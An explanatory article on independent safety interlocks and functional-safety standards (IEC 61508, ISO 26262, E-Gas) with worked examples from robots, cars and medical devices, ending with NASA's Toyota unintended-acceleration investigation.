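# Independent Safety Interlocks in Vehicles, Robots and Medical Devices

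## What is an independent safety interlock?

An independent safety interlock is a part of a machine that keeps it within a set limit even when the software running it is wrong. The limit may be a top speed, a force, a dose of radiation, or a zone that nobody may enter while something in it is moving. Cars, industrial robots and medical devices all contain interlocks, and international standards specify how reliable these must be and how independent of the rest of the machine.

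Suppose a robot arm lifts castings from one conveyor to another. A technician is inside the fence adjusting the gripper, and while anyone is in there the tool must not move faster than, say, 250 millimetres per second. Some weeks ago a programmer typed a speed in the wrong units, so the motion program now commands two metres per second. No check inside the program catches the error, because the speed is correct by the program's own arithmetic.

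A separate speed monitor has its own position sensors on the arm's joints and computes the tool's actual speed from successive readings. If the speed exceeds the limit, the monitor cuts the small current that holds closed a pair of contactors (heavy-duty relays) in the motors' power supply. The motors lose power, and springs clamp the brakes shut because current is no longer holding them open. This has to happen quickly, because at two metres per second the tool covers 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second. The monitor doesn't need information about castings or conveyors, or about why the arm sped up. A broken wire in the contactor circuit also stops the arm, because it cuts off the same current.

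The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical technology, uses an even simpler machine, a rotating blade under a hinged cover, in its basic guide to the subject (IEC, 2004). When someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, a circuit must cut the motor's power and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. A second requirement specifies how reliably the circuit must do this. The guide treats the two requirements together as the foundation of the discipline.

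### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Part 4 of the standard defines the terms, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety systems, repeats the main definitions. The *equipment under control* (EUC) is the "equipment, machinery, apparatus or plant" that does the work, here the arm with its motors and gripper. The *main controller* is the hardware and software that operate the equipment. IEC 61508 calls it the "EUC control system" and treats it as separate from the equipment.

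A *protective function* (called a "safety function" in the standards) is meant to bring the equipment into a safe state, or keep it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. Each function covers one such event, so a robot with a speed limit and a fence gate has at least two protective functions. An *interlock* is a protective function that blocks or stops a dangerous action unless a stated condition holds, such as the cover being down or the speed being under the limit.

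The function includes the whole chain from sensor to brake. For the blade, IEC counts the cover switch, the circuit, the contactors, the motor and the brake. Some of those parts also serve the machine's ordinary work, and even a well-separated interlock usually shares something with the machine it guards. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a guidance document for machine builders, states that the reaction of a machine's actuator can belong to both an operating function and a protective function.

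A *safe state* is a condition in which the danger in question is acceptably small. For the arm, that means standstill with the brakes on. The idea fits some protections badly. In *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, Ladkin (2008) gives the example of an airbag, which protects people but leaves the car as wrecked as it would have been without one. Read literally, the definition excludes the airbag, and Ladkin suggests counting it as an "honorary safety function". The standard's definitions are working tools, and readers shouldn't rely too heavily on their exact wording.

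*Integrity levels* grade how dependable a protective function must be. IEC 61508 defines four, from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (SIL stands for safety integrity level). *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), gives the limit on dangerous failures at each level for functions that must act at least once a year or continuously. The rate must be below one per 100,000 hours at SIL 1, and the limit is ten times lower at each higher level. IEC assigns the blade's interlock SIL 2. If operators lift the cover every day, that means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation.

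Functions that act less than once a year are rated by their probability of failing when needed. In Lundteigen's example, this probability is 0.005, or one failure in 200 demands, which also falls in SIL 2. If the danger comes up once a year, the accident the function should prevent happens about once in 200 years.

Carmakers use their own method, which assigns grades from ASIL A to ASIL D, and many machine builders use performance levels from PL a to PL e.

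### Worn parts and wrong programs

These rates describe *random hardware failures*, which come from wear or other degradation, such as contacts welding together or a solder joint cracking. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but engineers can estimate the failure rate over many parts. The usual remedies are better parts, regular tests and a second part beside the first. A second part helps because two healthy contactors will seldom weld shut in the same hour.

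IEC 61508 defines a *systematic failure*, by contrast, as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures can remove. Failures caused by software bugs are systematic. The units error in the robot program was present on the first day and will produce the same wrong speed every time the same instruction runs. IEC's machinery guidance notes that repair without modification usually leaves the cause in place, and that an engineer can trigger the failure at will by simulating the cause, which nobody could do with a cracked solder joint.

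Adding a duplicate, the standard remedy for worn parts, therefore doesn't protect against the bug. A second computer running the same motion program will command two metres per second at the same moment as the first. This is one form of *common-cause failure*, in which two or more parts fail from the same cause. A shared power supply can also produce it, as can a wrong requirement that two teams both follow.

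Resistance to systematic failures also "cannot usually be quantified precisely", according to the same guidance. Lundteigen explains that a higher integrity level for software requires more effort, with stricter rules for the architecture, programming, tools and working procedures. A SIL 3 rating for software therefore mostly describes how people wrote and checked it, and is not a measured failure rate.

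Until the 1980s, industrial protection systems used electromechanical relays for their logic. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted that they belonged in these systems. Lundteigen lists their reasons: relay circuits were easier to understand and verify, software faults could lie hidden until some rare condition triggered them, and each change to a program, though easy to make, might introduce a new fault. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, was the industry's attempt to set conditions for using programmable systems in this role. According to ISO/IEC, the field concentrated on random failures while protective functions were pure hardware, then shifted its attention to design mistakes as software took over those functions.

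One defence against such mistakes is rigorous development. The other is to put something different and much simpler next to the complicated program. According to the IEC's guide, nobody can in practice determine every failure mode of a complex electronic system or test all its possible behaviour. The guide contrasts these with "low complexity" systems, for which engineers can work out completely what happens under each fault. An example is a few limit switches that operate contactors to cut a motor's power. Much of an interlock's value comes from being in or near this class. The speed monitor repeats a single comparison, while the motion program may run to hundreds of thousands of lines.

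### Kinds of separation

Even a simple monitor can fail if a fault in the main controller spreads to it, for instance when the motion program overwrites the memory in which the monitor keeps its speed limit. The absence of such spreading failures is *freedom from interference*. A single cause may also disable the controller and the monitor at once. The monitor has *independence* when neither kind of failure can defeat the protection, and designers can make it more or less independent.

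The simplest arrangement is a check in the same program that compares the commanded speed with the limit before the command goes out. It catches a speed that is over the limit, but it shares everything with the code it guards, including any mistake the programmer made about units, and it stops working if the program hangs.

A memory partition makes the monitor more independent. An operating system or a hypervisor (software that keeps several programs on one chip apart) gives the monitor its own memory and a guaranteed share of processor time, so a stray write or an endless loop in the motion program cannot disrupt it. ISO/IEC give a sandbox or hypervisor as an example of separation that prevents AI software from affecting a protective function. The monitor and the motion program still share the chip, its clock, its power supply and the operating system or hypervisor.

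A monitor on a second processor keeps working if the main processor fails or its clock freezes. How well it protects against software bugs depends on its code, since a copy of the main processor's code contains the same bugs. A separate circuit is more independent because it has its own sensors, its own logic (which may be plain relays with no software) and its own means of cutting power. It shares little with the main system except the surroundings, such as heat or an electrical surge, and the people who wrote the requirements.

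A mechanical limit, such as a steel stop that bounds the arm's travel or gearing that makes a dangerous speed physically unreachable, has no signal to misread. But it is inflexible, because gearing that keeps the arm slow for the technician also keeps it slow for the rest of the shift. Strictly, such a limit falls outside functional safety, which covers only protection that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. IEC gives the example of an electric motor: a thermal sensor that switches the motor off before it overheats is functional safety, while insulation that withstands the heat is not. The guide still gives inherent safety through design "primary importance". IEC 61508 likewise puts safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and information for users last.

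This ranking is a rule of thumb, and a carefully designed partition can be better than a carelessly designed separate circuit. If the separate monitor takes its speed reading from the main controller's sensor, a fault in that sensor deprives both of a correct reading. Separation also doesn't correct a wrong limit. If 250 millimetres per second is too fast for the task, all of these arrangements will still allow that speed.

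Chemical plants separate control from protection to different degrees. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, describes designs that range from an air gap between the two, through shared networks and shared engineering workstations, to both running in the same logic unit. In that last design, the inputs and outputs are still separate, and in some products the processors are too. Older plants typically had the air gap. Integrated systems are increasingly common, though few are fully combined. The association says all of these designs have third-party certification to the current edition of IEC 61508, so certifiers evidently do not think the standard requires protection to have its own logic unit.

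### Separate the protection, or certify the controller

Under the standard, according to IEC's guide, a protective system may be separate from the main controller, or "the equipment control system may itself carry out safety functions". In the second case, the main controller becomes a safety-related system, and its makers must develop it with the rigour its integrity level requires. Ladkin also reads the standard as allowing both options, writing that the main controller "may or may not be" safety-related.

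Choosing separation brings demands of its own. A help page from an automation company, Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To...*, reproduces IEC's official answer on the point. To leave the main controller outside the safety rules, designers must meet four conditions:

- They assume that it fails dangerously more often than once in 100,000 hours.
- They demonstrate that it is at least as good as whatever rate they did assume.
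- They identify all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes.
- They keep it "separate and independent" from every safety-related system.

The figure in the first condition is the upper edge of SIL 1, so the risk analysis cannot treat a main controller developed outside the standard as more reliable than the worst system the standard recognises. Even if a robot maker is certain that its motion program goes wrong only once in a century, the analysis must assume a dangerous failure at least every eleven years or so, and the interlock must be designed for that higher rate.

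When one system carries several protective functions with different integrity levels, the strictest level applies to the entire system, unless there is "sufficient independence of implementation" between them. IEC's guide does not equate that phrase with separate hardware. But the rule gives designers a strong reason to keep the critical part small and isolated, which is probably why separation is so common even where the standard does not explicitly require it.

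Some machines can hardly have a separate interlock, because the control system itself provides the protection. The IEC's examples of safety-related systems include two such cases, fly-by-wire flight controls and anti-lock brakes. Lundteigen makes the same point about many machines and about railway signalling, where a control function falls under functional safety if safety depends on it working continuously in normal operation.

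### The family of standards

IEC 61508 is both a standard in its own right and a template for standards on particular products and sectors. Its first part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010), lists helping committees write those standards as a major objective.

| Standard | Covers | Relation to IEC 61508 | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
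| IEC 61508 | Electrical and programmable safety systems in general | The general standard | SIL 1–4 |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Adaptation for cars | ASIL A–D |
| IEC 62061 | Machinery | Adaptation for machinery | SIL 1–3 |
| ISO 13849 | Machinery | Separate origin; an alternative to IEC 62061 | PL a–e |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Indirect, through the two machinery standards | PL or SIL |

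Machinery has two standards because ISO 13849 was already in wide use when IEC 62061, which follows IEC 61508 more closely, was introduced. Machine builders may use either, as Lundteigen notes. ISO 10218 instead lists the protective functions a robot needs and relies on the machinery standards for how to build them dependably.

None of these documents is a law. A maker has to meet a standard's requirements only if it wants to claim conformity, but doing without that claim can be difficult. Ladkin reports that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a company has reduced risk as far as English law requires.

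Medical devices have their own standards, including IEC 60601-1 for the safety of electrical medical equipment and IEC 62304 for the life cycle of medical software. Both grew out of a tradition of risk management, in which the manufacturer identifies each hazard, controls it, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to IEC, the scope clause of IEC 61508-1 excludes medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 series, so a maker of infusion pumps can meet every standard that applies to the product without assigning a SIL. There is some overlap, since Lundteigen's chart of the IEC 61508 family includes IEC 62304, and IEC's 2004 guide lists a radiotherapy machine's dose interlock, which the Therac-25 notoriously lacked, among its examples.

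## How does ISO 26262 keep a car's protective functions separate from its main software?

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, adapts IEC 61508 to an industry where protection and control are hard to separate. According to the standard's guideline, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a vehicle's safety depends on "the behaviour of the control systems themselves". The standard therefore sets requirements for each dangerous malfunction, and the manufacturer decides which parts of the car must meet them. Separating the protective part from the rest can make those requirements easier to meet, provided the manufacturer can prove the separation.

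### From a hazard to a safety mechanism

Many cars have an electric steering column lock, a motor-driven bolt that stops a thief from turning the wheel. If the bolt engages while the car is moving, the driver can't steer. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, uses this lock as its worked example.

The first step is a hazard analysis. Engineers combine each malfunction with the driving situations in which it could occur, and rate every combination on three scales:

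- *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal).
- *Exposure* runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the car is in that situation. E4 covers situations that make up more than about a tenth of driving time.
- *Controllability* runs from C0 to C3 and reflects whether the people involved can still avoid the harm. In the definition from ISO (2018), those people can include passengers and people near the car as well as the driver.

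For a steering column that locks at 80 km/h on a country road, plausible ratings are S3, E4 and C3. The standard's table converts these ratings into an ASIL. A sum of 10, as here, gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, gives QM ("quality management"), meaning the maker's ordinary quality process is enough. If engineers judged that at least nine drivers in ten could cope with the locked column, controllability would drop to C2 and the result to ASIL C, so a one-point change in a rating can greatly affect later costs.

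An ASIL rating applies to a function, not to the hardware that runs it. Jama Software's vendor guide, *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, gives the example of cabin heating. Comfort heating is rated only QM, but windscreen demisting, which runs on the same hardware, needs its own rating because a driver who can't see out is in danger.

An ASIL is also a different kind of rating from the SIL of IEC 61508, which is stated as a probability. According to ISO, an ASIL mainly determines how thoroughly a maker must guard against systematic failures, though it also comes with numerical targets for random hardware failures.

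Each hazardous event rated A to D needs at least one *safety goal*. Here the goal could be that the column must not lock while the car is moving. A functional safety concept then states what the car must do to achieve the goal, for instance permit locking only at standstill. A technical safety concept states how hardware and software will do it, and engineers derive detailed hardware and software requirements from that. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System with Electronic Throttle* (Van Eikema Hommes, Becker and Najm, 2018) analysed a diesel vehicle's electronic accelerator for the US government, using ISO 26262 and a second method of hazard analysis, and derived 204 safety requirements from five safety goals.

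In ZVEI's example, the lock's controller receives the car's speed over the vehicle network. One piece of software processes the speed, a second permits locking only at zero speed, and a third operates the switch. A false request to lock does no harm, because the second piece blocks it while the car is moving. But if the first piece reports zero when the car is moving at 80 km/h, the second permits locking and the bolt engages.

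ZVEI adds a *safety mechanism* against that failure, the standard's term for a technical measure that detects or controls faults. The software may pass on a speed of zero only if the message's checksum and sequence number are correct. ZVEI adds no further check for the other two pieces, but it requires them to be simple and the maker to develop and test them to ASIL D. It accepts this for small, simple pieces because sometimes no adequate mechanism exists and the software has to work.

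All of this runs in a single repeating task on one controller. ZVEI simplified the example and assumes that other measures deal with hardware faults. Still, the protective function against an ASIL D hazard in the example is a short piece of software that runs on the same chip as the lock request it guards against.

### Splitting a requirement between two parts

Developing software to ASIL D is expensive, and the main application in a controller may be large. The standard offers a way to confine the expense, called *ASIL decomposition*. A manufacturer assigns the same safety requirement to two sufficiently independent parts, and each part may then carry a lower grade. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), the first edition of the part that governs the method, permits these splits:

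| Original grade | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the grade of the original safety goal. If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, each pair adds up to the original grade. These sums are better understood as a convention than as arithmetic with failure probabilities, because the standard assigns no failure probability to software. The convention rests on the idea that two different parts, made separately and with reasonable care, will rarely contain mistakes that defeat the same protection at the same time.

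When a safety requirement is split between two parts, each part must satisfy the original requirement by itself, so two measures that work only in combination don't qualify. Two copies of the same device or program generally don't qualify either, since they contain the same mistakes. If the parts are not sufficiently independent, both keep the original grade. Where one part is the ordinary function and the other is its safety mechanism, the standard recommends, but does not require, giving the mechanism the higher grade. ISO notes that the mechanism is generally the smaller and simpler of the two.

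Decomposition doesn't relax the original safety goal's targets for random hardware failures. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who had helped develop the standard, stresses that the method concerns systematic failures. It also reports that companies had applied the method in various ways, some not fully consistent with the standard's intent.

### A speed check, worked through

Favaro and Piovesan (2011), in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, work through a case much like the steering lock. Several sensors feed a microprocessor, and when their readings form the right combination, the application software starts a motor through a driver circuit. The safety goal is that the motor must never start when it shouldn't, and the hazard analysis assigned it ASIL D. The safe state is motor off.

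Every part in the chain is initially rated ASIL D, including each sensor, because one faulty sensor could start the motor by itself. The motor is a brushless three-phase type, which turns only if it gets precisely timed signals on three wires, and a broken driver circuit couldn't produce those by accident. The engineers can therefore lower the driver, the motor and the command line between processor and driver to QM without decomposition. This argument would fail for a simpler type of motor.

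Next, the engineers return to the hazard analysis and find that an unwanted start is dangerous only when the car is above a certain speed. They add a speed sensor and a check that keeps the motor from running when the car exceeds that speed. An accident now requires both a false start command and a speed check that fails to block it. To lower any grade, the engineers must also formally split the requirement and show that the two parts are independent.

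Favaro and Piovesan first keep the speed check and the application on one microprocessor, with the check at ASIL D(D) and the application at QM(D). They must then show that the application cannot defeat the check, although the two share memory, an arithmetic unit, firmware and probably an operating system. Any shared software that could violate the safety goal, such as the operating system, must meet ASIL D. The microprocessor must still meet the ASIL D targets for random hardware failures. Favaro and Piovesan conclude that this approach has too many problems.

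So they move the check to a separate component, which disables the driver circuit whenever the speed is above the threshold. This component could be a second microprocessor, but they suggest a programmable gate array, a chip that engineers configure once as a fixed logic circuit. It has its own clock and power supply, runs no operating system, and costs about a tenth as much as a full microprocessor. By their reading, it contains no software, so the standard's part on software doesn't apply to it. The gate array carries ASIL D(D), and the application on the main processor may be QM(D).

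The speed sensor still has to be as trustworthy as the check that relies on it, because if it sticks at zero, the check will allow the motor to run at any speed. The engineers also have to show that the main processor can't override the disabling signal, and that no single electrical fault can both start the motor and disable the check. Most of the benefit of the separate chip is that these arguments are much shorter than the ones needed for a shared operating system.

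The other splits suit this case less well. B(D) + B(D) would require two roughly equal processors running deliberately different software, which Favaro and Piovesan call prohibitively expensive. They also describe a C(D) + A(D) version in which the main processor gets the higher grade and the safety element the lower one. The recommendation is to give the safety mechanism the higher grade, but in that project the safety element was an older component that was already required.

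They say that decomposition is optional, that it is sometimes impossible on a chip that runs many functions, and that proving independence can cost more than the lower grade saves. They also warn that splitting within software is often harder and more expensive than splitting between pieces of hardware, contrary to what many engineers expect.

### Freedom from interference and independence

The standard uses two tests for separation, freedom from interference and independence, which engineers often confuse. Freedom from interference concerns only *cascading failures*, which spread from one part to another, while independence also covers common-cause failures. Exida, a functional-safety consultancy, points out that either kind of failure counts against the separation only if it leads to a safety goal being violated.

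ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the standard's vocabulary, illustrates why the difference matters with a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to its safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If something makes both sensors drift by the same amount, the comparison does not detect the drift. Neither sensor has disturbed the other, so the pair may be entirely free from interference, but the protection has failed.

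A manufacturer needs freedom from interference to put QM software on the same controller as an ASIL D function. To lower a grade by decomposition, it needs independence, because the lower grade depends on the second part still working when the first has failed. The formal search for shared causes of failure, called dependent failure analysis, is part of checking interlocks in general.

### How programs on one chip disturb each other

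ISO 26262 groups interference between programs under memory, timing and communication. ZVEI lists countermeasures for each, shown here for a speed check that shares a controller with a larger application:

| Shared resource | Example of interference | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The application overwrites the stored speed threshold | A memory protection unit, or a second copy of the value for comparison |
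| Processor time | An endless loop keeps the speed check from running | A watchdog timer, and monitoring of the order and timing of program steps |
| Exchanged data | A speed message arrives damaged, or an old one repeats | A checksum and a counter in every message, and plausibility checks |

Some of these measures prevent interference and others only detect it. A *memory protection unit* is hardware in the processor that blocks a program from writing outside its own area. A cheaper alternative is to store each important value twice, the second time with every bit inverted, and compare the two before use. The application can still overwrite the threshold, but a stray write will almost certainly leave two values that no longer match. Detection is enough if the controller can still reach a safe state in time. ZVEI reports that projects at ASIL C and D typically need the protection unit, while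 lighter measures are often sufficient at A and B.

A *watchdog* is a timer that resets the processor, or triggers some other safe reaction, unless the program signals it at regular intervals. A simple watchdog can miss a fault where the program keeps signalling but skips the speed check. Also monitoring the order of the program's steps catches this fault. ZVEI considers this extra monitoring typically necessary only at ASIL C and D.

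The weakest measure for protecting exchanged data is a plausibility check. If one message gives a speed of 100 km/h and the next, 20 milliseconds later, gives 0 km/h, the receiver can reject the second. Checksums and counters catch more errors, including a message that repeats because the sender has frozen, but they protect data only in transit. If the sending controller calculates the wrong speed, it will still attach a valid checksum. ZVEI's analysis of the steering lock therefore also requires the speed signal to arrive with ASIL D quality, a requirement that the designer of the sending side must meet.

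The countermeasures must meet the highest ASIL on the controller, since everything depends on them. They also use processor time, and older software is hard to partition because its safety-related and ordinary functions are often entangled.

### The deadline for a protective function

Detecting a fault helps only if the reaction comes soon enough. The *fault-tolerant time interval* is the shortest time from a fault to the dangerous event if no protective function acts. The rule is

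fault detection time + fault reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval.

The gate array in Favaro and Piovesan's design avoids most of this problem. It keeps the driver circuit disabled whenever the car is above the threshold, so a false start command at speed has no effect and doesn't need to be detected. Suppose a steering lock instead leaves the circuit enabled and has a monitor that cuts it only after measuring current in the motor while the car is moving. The following numbers are illustrative.

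The bolt reaches the column 100 milliseconds after the motor starts, so the fault-tolerant time interval is 100 milliseconds. The monitor takes a reading every 10 milliseconds and acts only after three bad readings in a row, so that electrical noise doesn't trigger it. In the worst case, the fault occurs just after a reading, and detection takes 30 milliseconds. Cutting the power and stopping the motor takes another 40 milliseconds, for a total of 70, which leaves a margin of 30.

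If a later software update slows the readings to one every 25 milliseconds to free up processor time, detection takes up to 75 milliseconds and the total rises to 115. The monitor then reacts too late, even though it still works as its programmer intended. The same calculation limits the memory checks above, because a comparison that runs once a second cannot protect against a fault that can hurt someone within a tenth of a second.

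### What the standard leaves to the manufacturer

ISO 26262 does not require a car to have a separate hardware limiter for speed, torque or anything else. The guideline's airbag example has two independent acceleration sensors and two independent firing circuits, both of which must close before the airbag fires. But the text states only that a technical safety concept "can" specify this design.

A manufacturer may also skip internal separation and develop all the software in a controller to the highest ASIL that any of its functions needs. ZVEI calls this "Maximum ASIL Design" and describes it as the typical choice when a large share of the software is safety-related. This avoids the work of partitioning and the processor time it uses, but even trivial functions need ASIL D development, and it is hard to include third-party software with an unknown history. ZVEI also acknowledges that software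 developed to a high ASIL can still contain errors, which this design has no barrier to contain. "Mixed ASIL Design" instead keeps software with different ASILs on one controller and relies on the countermeasures for memory, time and messages. Some manufacturers also add monitors of the function and the processor on top of the main software, as the next section describes.

According to ISO (2018), a company that claims compliance with ISO 26262 must meet each requirement unless it shows that the requirement doesn't apply, or has a reasoned case, evaluated under the standard's own procedure, that non-compliance is acceptable. Notes and examples are guidance only. ZVEI says that approval of a new vehicle type doesn't depend on ISO 26262, but it advises companies to treat compliance as necessary because most contracts with electronics suppliers require it and a German carmaker may owe compensation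 if it can't prove that it followed the state of the art.

### Functions that work as designed

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, and explicitly excludes their "nominal performance". Suppose an emergency braking system fails to recognise an overturned lorry because its designers never considered how one looks from behind. The car hits the lorry even though the camera and processor work and the software meets its specification. ISO 26262 does little to address this hazard because nothing has malfunctioned.

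A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers this case under the name *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. It deals with functions that are inadequate for the situations in which they operate, and with reasonably foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual road layout, rather than for faults. They then improve or restrict the function and test it again. They also search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet, though no integrity level measures how complete that search has been.

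The two standards are hard to combine in automated driving. Low sun could dazzle two cameras at once even if they came from different suppliers, had separate processors and power supplies, and passed every test of independence for malfunctions. *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019) applies decomposition to the chain from cameras, radar and laser sensors through to the driving decisions, and proposes widening the analysis of dependent failures to include such technological shortcomings. A check on wheel speed alone is much less exposed to them. It blocks the motor above the threshold whether the application has malfunctioned or is working as designed.

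The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and a third is being drafted. Work on the new Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The comment period on a second working draft of Part 9, which contains the decomposition rules, closed on 3 March 2026, according to ISO's project record, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*. The draft's scope still excludes nominal performance. The certification company UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would be published no earlier than 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics it needs to cover. A working draft must still go through several rounds of drafting and voting, so even 2027 looks optimistic.

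## How does a separate monitor stop a car from accelerating by itself?

In older cars, a cable ran from the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls how much air enters a petrol engine. With an electronic throttle, sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer calculates how far the valve should open, and a small motor moves it. Cables could stick or snap, but the computer introduced a new risk, that it could miscalculate. German carmakers guard against this with the *E-Gas monitoring concept*, three layers of checks in and around the engine computer.

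Audi, BMW, Porsche, Volkswagen and Daimler developed E-Gas together. According to Whiteberry's *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), an engineer's commentary on the working group's document, the companies found that their existing monitoring systems were almost the same. They agreed on a common version that suppliers could also use without legal or patent worries. ISO 26262 doesn't require E-Gas, although one of the concept's 17 guidelines requires designers to follow ISO 26262. The use of E-Gas has spread beyond engines. Texas Instruments (2023), which makes microcontrollers for cars, calls it "well-trusted" and suitable for other applications that meet certain conditions. Gravagnone (2025) used it in an industrial project on an ASIL C actuator, described in *Functional Safety Analysis and Embedded Safety Mechanisms Implementation for ASIL C Automotive*.

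*E-GAS Monitoring Concept 의 ISO 26262* (멘토_, 2022) summarises the hazard analysis behind E-Gas for Korean engineers. The analysis rates unintended acceleration ASIL B, but missing acceleration and unintended deceleration only QM. The monitor can therefore respond to almost any suspected fault by reducing engine power, without working out the ideal amount, so it can be much simpler than the software it checks. The guidelines permit stopping the engine altogether only when no other controllable reaction is possible.

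### Three levels, three faults

Level 1 is the software that runs the engine. Level 2 compares level 1's results with permitted values, and level 3 checks that the processor works. The following faults, with illustrative numbers, show what each level adds.

Level 1 also checks its own sensors and actuators. If the wire from one of the two pedal sensors breaks, Level 1 detects that the two readings no longer match. It first treats the sensor as suspect, in case the mismatch is only electrical noise. If the mismatch persists, it confirms the defect and limits engine power, so that the driver can still get off the road.

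Suppose the sensors work, but a programming error makes level 1 demand far too much torque. Level 2 has its own code, which calculates the highest torque that the pedal and other inputs permit. With the driver's foot barely on the pedal, that limit might be 60 newton-metres. Level 2 also estimates the engine's actual torque from measurements such as air flow and engine speed. If the estimate stays at 150 newton-metres for more than a fraction of a second, level 2 cuts the power.

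The same comparison catches a valve that jams open after level 1 has commanded the right torque. 멘토_ lists two causes of unintended acceleration: the computer can define the wrong torque, or it can carry out the right one incorrectly. Engineers must develop level 2 independently of level 1, so that one mistake doesn't affect both, and must ensure that neither level interferes with the other.

Levels 1 and 2 commonly run on the same processor. If a defect makes it multiply wrongly, level 1 may command too much torque while level 2 calculates a limit that is too high by the same factor. Level 3 therefore includes a separate monitoring chip, which sends the processor a stream of test questions. The blog post *EGAS Architecture Concept* explains that this is a stricter form of watchdog. A processor with a faulty multiplier could still send an ordinary watchdog its regular signal, but the monitoring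 chip requires the right answer on time. If the processor doesn't provide it, the monitoring chip cuts power to the throttle motor through its own circuit, and springs bring the valve back almost to its closed position.

That circuit could itself fail without anyone noticing, because the car never uses it in normal driving. The guidelines therefore require a test of the shut-off paths in every driving cycle, the period from starting the engine to switching it off.

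The question-and-answer test can't detect incorrect torque. A working processor gives correct answers even while it runs a faulty program, so a car with level 3 but no level 2 has little protection against software mistakes. The long dispute over Toyota's throttle was largely about this lack of protection.

### Toyota's two processors

Toyota introduced its electronic throttle on the Camry in the 2002 model year. In August 2009, a Toyota-built Lexus reached more than 100 mph (160 km/h) in San Diego and crashed, killing all four occupants. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) recounts that investigators blamed the wrong type of floor mat for trapping the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled cars for floor mats and for sticking pedals. Many owners' complaints fitted neither explanation, and the US road-safety regulator asked NASA to examine the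 electronics.

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes an engine computer with two processors. The main processor controls the throttle, fuel and ignition. The second, a monitor chip, exchanges data and a regular signal with the main processor and can cut power to the throttle motor. Both must be working for the motor to run. The engineers identified five fail-safe modes:

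| Trouble | Response |
|---|---|
| One pedal sensor fails | The throttle opens at most about 15 degrees above idle, out of a range of 84 |
| Both pedal sensors fail | The engine only idles |
| The throttle motor or its sensors fail | The motor loses power and springs hold the valve almost closed |
| The engine exceeds 2,500 rpm with the pedal released | The computer cuts the fuel |
| A processor fails, or the valve jams open with high air flow | The engine shuts off |

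The fuel cut is a good example of diversity because it limits engine speed even when the throttle valve has jammed. The monitor chip was a second processor, but it provided only a limited check. According to NASA, it did not repeat the main processor's calculations and compare the results, and it ran no diagnostics on the raw sensor values. In E-Gas terms, it performed many of the functions of level 3 but did not provide an independent level 2.

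### NASA finds no electronic cause

The engineers focused on the 2005 Camry. They used automated tools to search more than 280,000 lines of code for paths that could open the throttle, and they tested six cars bought from owners who had complained. Electromagnetic interference well above certification levels sometimes slowed or stalled the engines but never made them accelerate.

One owner's pedal contained a tin whisker, a fine metal crystal that had grown between two contacts and partly short-circuited the sensor signals. This fault could make the throttle jump to 15 degrees when the driver pressed the pedal in a certain way, but the throttle closed again when the driver released the pedal.

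NASA identified two ways the electronics could in theory open the throttle wide without recording a fault. Both pedal signals could fail at voltages that match those of a pressed pedal. Or the main processor's software could open the throttle while still running the fuel and ignition properly, satisfying the watchdog and exchanging normal data with the monitor chip. The engineers found no sign of the double sensor failure in the six cars, and no path in the code that led to the software failure.

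NASA's engineers concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings described in the complaints, but added that the lack of proof of an electronic cause "does not mean it could not occur". The US transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, left out this caveat when he announced that there was "no electronic-based cause" for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas.

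The complaint records give the conclusion some support. Between 2000 and 2010 the regulator received 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration, 3,054 of them about Toyotas. Complaints rose with publicity but did not rise consistently when Toyota introduced electronic throttles in its various models. This is fairly good evidence that the electronics didn't cause most of the incidents, but it can't rule out a fault that affects a few cars a year.

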